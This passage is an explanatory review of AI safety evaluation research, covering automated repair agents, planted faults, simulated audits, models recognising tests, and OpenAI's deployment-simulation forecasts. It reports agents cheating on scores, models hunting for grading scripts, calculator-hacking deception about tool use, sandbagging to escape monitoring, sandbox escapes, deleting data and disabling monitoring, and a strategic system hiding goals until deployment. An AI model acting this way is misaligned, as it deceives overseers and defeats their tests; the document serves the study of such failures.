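The agents could see their scores, so the researchers hid one more benchmark for each failure from them. For all ten failures, the model repaired with the leaderboard's top method beat the original on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI agent holds simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The repaired models did better on almost every failure and length of conversation. Petri is a more independent check than the hidden benchmark, because the researchers used that benchmark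 to choose which methods to audit. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

One result is directly useful to developers. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't test their ideas before submitting them, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts and keep the best. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

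Anthropic's summary reports a larger difference for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. According to the same page, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which implies that the best human closed roughly 65% to 70% of the gap. The experiment is stronger evidence that being able to test and revise helps than that AI agents have better ideas than people.

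Another monitor found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which is the same problem as a developer retesting a model until it passes. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported, but they acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% probably overstates the improvement, because Sonnet 5 was optimising against a Petri audit and the score comes from the same kind of audit.

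The study's blog version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. The cycle needs a benchmark, and rare or new failures may not have one. The researchers also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That seems like the most important test still to run, because training on a few thousand reasoning problems doubled the cheating rate in He and colleagues' experiment.

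*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices, because much of the research involves vague tasks that people find hard to check. The developer would then be confident in a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can score, so their success doesn't show that agents could handle the vaguer tasks.

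### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

The experiments with planted faults can mislead if those faults differ from the ones ordinary training produces, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow topics, including false facts and risky financial advice. It compared each model's internal activity before and after this training, as the model read only the first few words of unrelated web text. The differences were often enough to reveal the topic. An AI agent that could see them was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

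Real faults may leave no such trail, because they can emerge from a huge and varied training set. Tools that read a model's internal activity might therefore do well on planted faults and badly on real ones. Reading such trails can't explain all the successes in AuditBench, since the best tools there used only the models' outputs. But the text-completion tool did best on models trained on documents, which may only mean that it suited how the researchers had planted the fault.

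But planted faults might also be harder to find than ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to reveal the planted behaviour, as Marks and others had done. Models with an ordinary fault, such as deleting tests that won't pass, usually haven't been trained to conceal it. So the detection rates could be too high or too low for real faults, and nobody knows which.

Researchers can respond by planting faults more realistically. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the readable traces, but sometimes the model then learned the intended fault less well. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a faulty model's internal activity and written reasoning look natural before using it in experiments. AuditBench instead varies the training method, which at least shows how much the results depend on that choice.

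Another response is to look for faults that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent found unexpected behaviour in Claude 4 models before release, so such agents can find more than planted faults. The finding doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the agent missed.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) provides a more realistic test case, because the fault arose during ordinary training. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, almost never complied with harmful requests at one stage of training. After the next stage, it complied far more often if the request also included a harmless formatting instruction. Nobody had deliberately put harmful examples into the data. Standard safety tests missed the fault because they present harmful requests without such instructions. Now that researchers know the trigger, they can use the model to test whether their methods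 would have found the fault and whether a repair removes it.

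## Simulated scenarios and models that recognise a test

Standard tests missed the OLMo fault because none of them contained the formatting instruction that set it off. Nobody can write out every combination of request and circumstance, so developers increasingly use one AI model to invent situations for testing another. The results are useful only if the model under test behaves in an invented situation much as it would in a real one.

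### Inventing a world for an agent

A simulated scenario for the bug-fixing agent could begin as a short note: the agent works for a payments company, one test fails for a reason it can't fix, and its manager wants the patch by noon. A second model, the auditor, uses the note to write the agent's instructions and play the manager. It also makes up the output of each command as the agent runs it, including the contents of any file the agent opens. After perhaps thirty turns, a third model, the grader, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deceiving the manager or deleting things without permission.

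Chen and colleagues audited their repaired models with Petri, a tool Anthropic built so that a researcher could test a guess about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. The company has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

Later versions were designed to make the invented world more convincing. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models from recognising the test. Petri 3.0 followed in May, when an independent nonprofit, Meridian Labs, took over the tool. This version lets researchers adjust the auditor and the model under test separately. Anthropic also designed an add-on for it, Dish, to run scenarios with the model's real standing instructions and the real software that connects it to its tools. If the bug-fixing agent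 were tested with Dish, only the customer and the code would be fake.

Petri searches for many kinds of misbehaviour. Bloom, Anthropic's other tool, now works with Petri and examines one chosen behaviour in depth. A developer might use Petri to discover that the agent sometimes hides failed tests, then use Bloom to find out when it does so, before and after a repair.

Failure rates from such tools depend on how the researcher counts failures. An auditor may rewind a conversation and try a different approach when the first one goes nowhere, which helps it find faults but splits one scenario into several branches. If the agent deletes a file on only the second of four branches, the failure rate for that scenario is 100% when the researcher counts a failure on any branch, 25% when averaging over the branches, and zero when counting only the last branch.

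The grader makes mistakes too. Suppose it catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts, and the agent fails in 1% of scenarios. In 10,000 transcripts, the grader will flag 95 real failures and 198 clean runs, so the measured failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. If a repair then halves the true rate, the measured rate only falls to about 2.5%, and a developer could easily conclude that a good repair had barely worked.

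These numbers are invented, but AI graders do have known biases. They can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers or models from their own developer, according to Business Standard's report on a paper Anthropic published in November 2026. A grader might pass dangerous instructions because a warning precedes them. Anthropic therefore recommends checking graders against human experts. This matters even more when a developer chooses repairs by the grader's score, because the developer can then overoptimise against the grader just as it can against a reward model.

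### What a single prompt leaves out

The November paper, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), is mostly about designing better tests. It concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, this means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone designed. Many of those tests have traditionally been single prompts, which the paper argues miss harm that develops over a conversation.

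Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user wants help with a romance scam but presents it step by step as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless on its own. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth.

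Anthropic counts a whole conversation as a failure if any reply in it is inappropriate. This can give a much higher failure rate than testing only opening messages. Suppose the chances of a bad reply at each of five steps are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 8% and 20%, given that the earlier replies were fine. The failure rate would be 0.1% in a test of opening messages, but 28% of full conversations would contain a bad reply.

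A fixed script of five messages is a better test than a single message, but the second message may not fit the model's first reply. A simulated user can respond to what the model said. But no two runs are the same, so the developer needs more of them to tell whether a new version has improved.

The paper also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, while giving no help to someone in crisis. If a developer trains a model to do well on such a test, the score will rise as the model gets worse for the people the test was meant to protect. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. These recommendations come from the company's own experience, and the scam example shows how a single prompt can miss a problem, but not how often this happens.

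### How often models notice

A more realistic conversation still won't help much if the model recognises it as a test. A 2025 study by Needham and others measured this by asking nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Human reviewers scored 0.996. The models also guessed "test" too often, including for real conversations.

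The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in later OpenAI research, a model asked the same question identified standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time, but found it much harder to tell replayed real conversations from ordinary use. Asking a model whether it is in a test gives it the idea, so it matters more how often a model considers this unprompted and whether doing so changes what it does.

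Developers now report on this in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during each audit conversation, and a second AI model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema gives the share of conversations that reached this score:

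| Model | Conversations in which test recognition appeared to affect a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures are high, but a developer can't use them to correct the audit's results. An agent that suspects a test might write a note saying so and carry on as usual, or it might decide against deleting a file it would otherwise have deleted. Both could count towards the 43%. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, and this seems fair. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

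OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra similarly reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed about equally well on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi takes the equal scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but if he expects this because of evaluation awareness, he is assuming that awareness raises scores, and it sometimes lowers them.

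All these measurements could also be too low. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes cases in which a model adjusts its behaviour to a test without mentioning it, so reading its output would not reveal the adjustment. Most of the open models in that paper almost never mentioned being tested. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

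*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that recognition of a test depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the setting was realistic. If that holds for larger models, developers should spend less effort on making file names convincing and more on choosing tasks that someone would actually assign.

### Did the training work, or did the model notice?

Evaluation awareness makes repairs harder to judge, because a repair may teach the model to behave better or to recognise the test more often. The best-known attempt to separate these effects is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Schoen and others at Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information the user needs. They gave OpenAI's o3 model written principles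 against such actions and trained it to reason about them before acting.

Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Over the same training, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both pairs of figures describe the same runs, the extra mentions could account for at most 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points of improvement, and only if every additional run with a mention would otherwise have contained a covert action. This calculation doesn't cover runs in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

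The researchers therefore intervened on the model's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed the thought that it was in a test and rarer when they inserted it, as Apollo's chief executive explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). So the model behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested. The training may well have produced a large improvement too, but we can't assume the 0.4% rate would hold in real use.

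Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features connected with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", the rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%. According to the Longterm Wiki, misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Awareness of the test may have been preventing some of this misbehaviour. Some could also be a side effect of the suppression, since a model that is less able to notice suspicious content may be easier to talk into something harmful. The experiment gives a reason to distrust the 0%, but the higher rates aren't necessarily accurate either.

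Training may be making the problem worse. Hobbhahn reports stated awareness of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, and says that some models searched for the grading script during a test. These are different models, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, working out what the grader checks often helps a model earn a high reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call for studying such reasoning now, while researchers can still observe it directly in current models.

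### Warnings ignored in the test and respected in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested six OpenAI models and found the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In their test, agents encountered warnings during long tasks and passed if they respected them. For comparison, they took similar situations from anonymised records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

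According to the news site Infobae, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being evaluated appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. A developer relying only on the test results would have considerably overestimated how often the models ignored warnings in real use.

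The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have been what mattered. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it respected them 22.8% of the time. The overall rate was 46.1%. This makes some sense, because a warning in a file or a command's output looks a lot like an instruction planted by an attacker, and an agent that ignores it would pass a prompt injection test but fails this one.

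Those percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour. Some warnings may have looked more suspicious than others, leading models both to suspect an attack and to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it.

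*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its abilities rather than of its safety. A single figure for evaluation awareness combines these two cases, even though they push the result in opposite directions.

The same ambiguity affects Siren, a set of more than 1,700 scenarios that Anthropic published in November 2026. Each one gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weak sandbox, with something useful left outside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent Claude models looked or reached outside 21–32% of the time, but only about 2% of the time or less when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules. Clear rules probably do help, and they are easy to add. But they also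 reveal what the scenario is testing, so the improvement in real use could be smaller.

In the comparison between the warnings test and Codex, Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the test's warnings may have been harder to interpret. The comparison also covered only six models from one company and one behaviour, so it can't establish how common such gaps are. OpenAI reports that the models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate.

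The original worry remains. A newer model that is better at guessing the objective could score higher on the test while behaving the same in Codex, which would shrink or even reverse the gap. The study also measured ordinary work, in which an agent usually gains nothing by hiding its intentions. An agent could respect nearly every routine warning and still behave badly on the rare occasion when it had a strong reason to.

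### A system that is waiting for the real thing

The hardest case for testing is a system that has goals its developers wouldn't accept and behaves well so that they will release it. In an essay on the limits of oversight, Vojta and Tomáš ask whether tests before deployment would catch such a system. They assume that it is capable enough to cause serious harm, plans ahead, and knows roughly how developers test and use AI, but they don't claim that such a system is likely.

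Their argument starts from the effort it takes to create a test. Someone can type a question about seizing power in a minute, so a system that receives one has good reason to suspect a test. A system working inside an AI company, by contrast, might see years of research records, messages between colleagues and the results of real experiments, all consistent with each other and with public events. An outside evaluator would have to invent all of this. The more they invent, the more details they can get wrong, and a few that don't fit could reveal the test.

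Developers build capable systems to do important work, which usually requires a lot of real information. The situations where misbehaviour would do the most damage therefore tend to be ones that nobody has the resources to simulate convincingly. Vojta and Tomáš call this a conjecture and acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

A system that misbehaves whenever it doesn't notice a test would need to recognise almost every test to avoid being caught. If it recognised 99% of 1,000 tests, it would still misbehave in the other ten, and the developer would probably catch it. But a system that knows its recognition is imperfect has a reason to behave well whenever it is unsure, so it could pass without recognising almost every test. The same caution would also lead it to behave well in any real situation that might be a test. More realistic tests extend this benefit by making the system unsure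 in more situations.

The remaining danger comes from situations that the system can confidently identify as real. Vojta and Tomáš call this ability deployment awareness, and it matters more than recognising tests because the system needs it only occasionally. The system might be certain that its actions are real in only one important task out of 100. If it behaves well everywhere else, it will pass every test, including those it mistakes for real use. A safe system would pass just as reliably, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1 and further tests provide no evidence of whether the system is safe.

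That conclusion applies only to this kind of system. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a model has an 89% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of having an ordinary fault and a 1% chance of being strategic in this sense. If the tests would catch every ordinary fault, a clean result raises the chance that the model is safe to almost 99%. The chance that it is strategic also rises, but only from 1% to 1.1%. The tests have removed most of the original risk, but they can't reduce the risk that the model is strategic. How much that matters depends on whether 1% was a reasonable starting estimate, which the tests can't show either.

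Developers can also make the argument's assumptions less true, for example by using their own records, which would be very hard for an outsider to fake. Kumari reports that Anthropic has begun to base some test scenarios on real transcripts from inside the company. This makes the tests more like the work the model will do there, though it helps less with a customer's confidential data.

Developers could also limit what the system can find out. Vojta and Tomáš stress that the limits must apply in real use as well as in tests. If a system never has internet access in important tests but always has it in deployment, it can use that difference to tell which situation it is in. Applying the same limits everywhere would remove this clue, but it would also make the system less useful, and they expect people under time pressure to start approving whatever the system requests. They think such measures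 are worth trying but doubt that they solve the problem.

Adding deliberate errors to real work, so that errors no longer indicate a test, may not stop a system from recognising tests. Developers can only copy the flaws they know about, and the system may use others. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that even a model that mistakes a test for real use may act differently in deployment because of distribution shift.

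Another approach is to measure whether a model could deceive an audit if it tried, and use the result to decide how much to trust the audit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests this because it argues that a clean audit is weak evidence about models that often recognise that they are being audited and can strategically conceal their aims. A clean audit would be more convincing if the model did badly at concealment while really trying. However, a strategic model might deliberately do badly on this measurement too. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that a model could underperform in tests to reduce the monitoring it faces.

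## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

A developer can check how well its tests predict real use by forecasting a model's failure rates before release and measuring them afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with ChatGPT at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They used deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages from recent real conversations with its predecessor, and researchers count how often the new model misbehaves.

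### How a replay works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
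4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each one and count. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the two rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded business accounts, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results cover only part of how people use these models.

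The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe content, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's usual hard prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They registered three hypotheses in advance: the simulation would beat the forecast from the old model's rates, it would beat the hard prompts, and no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 real replies.

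A forecast checked after release is stronger evidence than a passed test. A passed test is evidence about real use only if the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way in both, and passing doesn't establish either condition. If one of these assumptions is badly wrong, a forecast will usually miss, and the size of the miss shows how far to trust the next forecast. But comparing forecasts with outcomes can't reveal errors the grader makes equally before and after release. If the grader overlooks half of all invented tool results in both periods, the forecast and the outcome will still agree.

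### What the forecasts got right

For nine kinds of unsafe content, the researchers could compare the simulation with the hard prompts across three model changes. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model scored perfectly on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate worsened from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to nine correct forecasts out of ten, against seven for the hard prompts. The researchers also chose the 13 cases by how much the real rates had changed, which a developer can't know before release. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard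 prompts 16 times.

The forecasts also came close to the real rates. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 counts the same as the step from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

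These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, but GPT-5.2's old rates do almost as well, at about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

The simulation was most useful where behaviour had changed, as some of the GPT-5.4 results show:

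| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer who assumed that nothing would change would have missed the tripling of lies about tools, while the simulation forecast it almost exactly.

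Replayed conversations also largely avoid the problem of models recognising a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.12% of replays as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning addressed how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.076% of replays and 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of the time in standard alignment tests.

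These results show that replays look about as test-like as real conversations, but a model might still be able to tell the two apart if it looked for differences. One possible difference is that real use includes tool errors and unexpectedly changed files, which make models suspect a test. According to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this is why replays without simulated tools arouse less suspicion than real use.

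### Where the forecasts failed

The first hypothesis failed, because the simulation did no better overall than assuming the old rates. The researchers scored each forecast with a standard measure of loss. If p is the forecast rate and q is the share of real replies that the grader flagged, the loss is

−[q·ln p + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals q. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three.

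On this measure, the same proportional error counts for more when the behaviour is common, so three rows of the table largely decide the result. The simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but its gain on lying about tools nearly offset the loss on fabricated facts. OpenAI later acknowledged that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise, so the largest loss may partly reflect bad measurement.

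Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the researchers couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler forecasts, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

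| Version | Beat the old rates | Beat the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with errors corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they weren't significantly better than either alternative. The final result against the hard prompts is significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

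The third hypothesis fared better. An audit of the real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. A new kind that occurred in 3 of every 100,000 replies would have appeared about 20 times in the sample. The conclusion depends on the audit catching any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and there is little evidence that it does.

### Calculator hacking

Most of that evidence comes from calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment that the researchers know of in these releases. It began with GPT-5.1, which used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, so a user could believe it had looked something up. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe this form of reward hacking as something the model learned to do.

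When the researchers later replayed conversations from before GPT-5.1's release, their audit found the behaviour. This suggests that a replay can reveal a fault that nobody has written a test for, even though the original conversations contained no example of it. But this is only one success, the fault was fairly common, and the researchers ran the search after OpenAI already knew about it.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large drop, while the real rate about tripled. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would also have given too low a forecast, but only by a factor of about three.

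To find out why forecasts go wrong, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and the users' messages are the same as in real use, any difference from real use comes from the replay setup or chance. Comparing this replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations shows how much the change in conversations matters.

Suppose that replaying the old conversations gives a rate of 20, replaying the new ones gives 40, and the real rate is 30 (invented numbers). The change in conversations makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2, while the setup makes it too high by a factor of 1.33. These errors partly cancel, so the final forecast is off by only a factor of 1.5, which can make the method look more accurate than it is.

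Most of the largest errors came from the replay setup. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replays were generated with different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer can fix software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product, and conversations could change much more when a model gains new abilities.

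### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replays are harder with agents, because each step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original run. If the bug-fixing agent's task involved a customer's database, the developer would need to restore the database as it was at the time of that run. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live database could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

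Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This model could see the original run, so an identical command got an identical result. It also had a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run many commands. It could search a database of past commands and responses, and read from network services without changing them.

They tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed a version of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated continuations of a run and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all four kinds. If the imitation were perfect, the rate would be 50%.

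That result depends on how good the judge is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a figure of 42% when GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge. The newer model may have been better at spotting fakes, or its runs may have been harder to imitate. The original run is also least helpful when the new agent behaves quite differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs an accurate simulation.

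A more direct check compares the simulation's failure rates with known ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real use, roughly within the margin of error.

### Replaying public conversations

Only developers have the private conversations used in the main experiment, so outsiders can't repeat it. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Three models each answered 100,000 of these conversations.

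Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough for an outsider to get a rough idea of a model's common failures, but not to check a developer's claim that a failure rate has fallen by a third.

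Sheahan and Carroll found that replaying WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the real rate, even though the conversations took place years before the fault existed. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few resemble a long coding task.

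They also used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri tests for serious misbehaviour under pressure, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday behaviour may predict serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, but they don't know which explanation is right. If the scores mostly reflect everyday faults, a good overall Petri score is weaker evidence about rare, serious failures than it seems.

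### Use in later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but its record of checked forecasts has hardly grown. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts for the model, but called the method experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By the time GPT-5.6 came out in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future. Improving the method is reasonable, but a developer could also keep the old version running long enough to score its forecasts.

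For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI first checked the setup by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. It treated a difference as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so chance alone could produce about two such results in 20 comparisons.

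The simulation showed no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier version of the simulation had badly underestimated that behaviour, so this result needed confirmation from real use.

The forecast for coding agents inside OpenAI got some confirmation. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling monitoring. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it saw increases of similar size. This is probably the most useful forecast so far, because it predicted a serious problem in a setting where replays are hard. However, some of the replayed runs came from a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which helped the forecast.

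### What a replay can't reach

OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Developers could replay more of the riskier conversations and adjust the estimate to account for the oversampling, but this helps only with failures that old conversations can trigger.

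Each replay also produces only one response. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, so this may matter little for average rates, but it could matter more for harm that develops over a conversation. If a scammer gave up after GPT-5.2 refused a second request, there are no later messages to replay, so a replay can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have helped with a fifth.

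Many of the dishonesty estimates depend on the model's written reasoning, because a grader can often tell that a model knew a claim was false only by reading it. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour in the WildChat test rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Models may also start to hide their intentions or reason less clearly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer its behaviour from its reasoning. If such a change makes the grader miss more dishonesty both before and after release, the forecasts will still look accurate.

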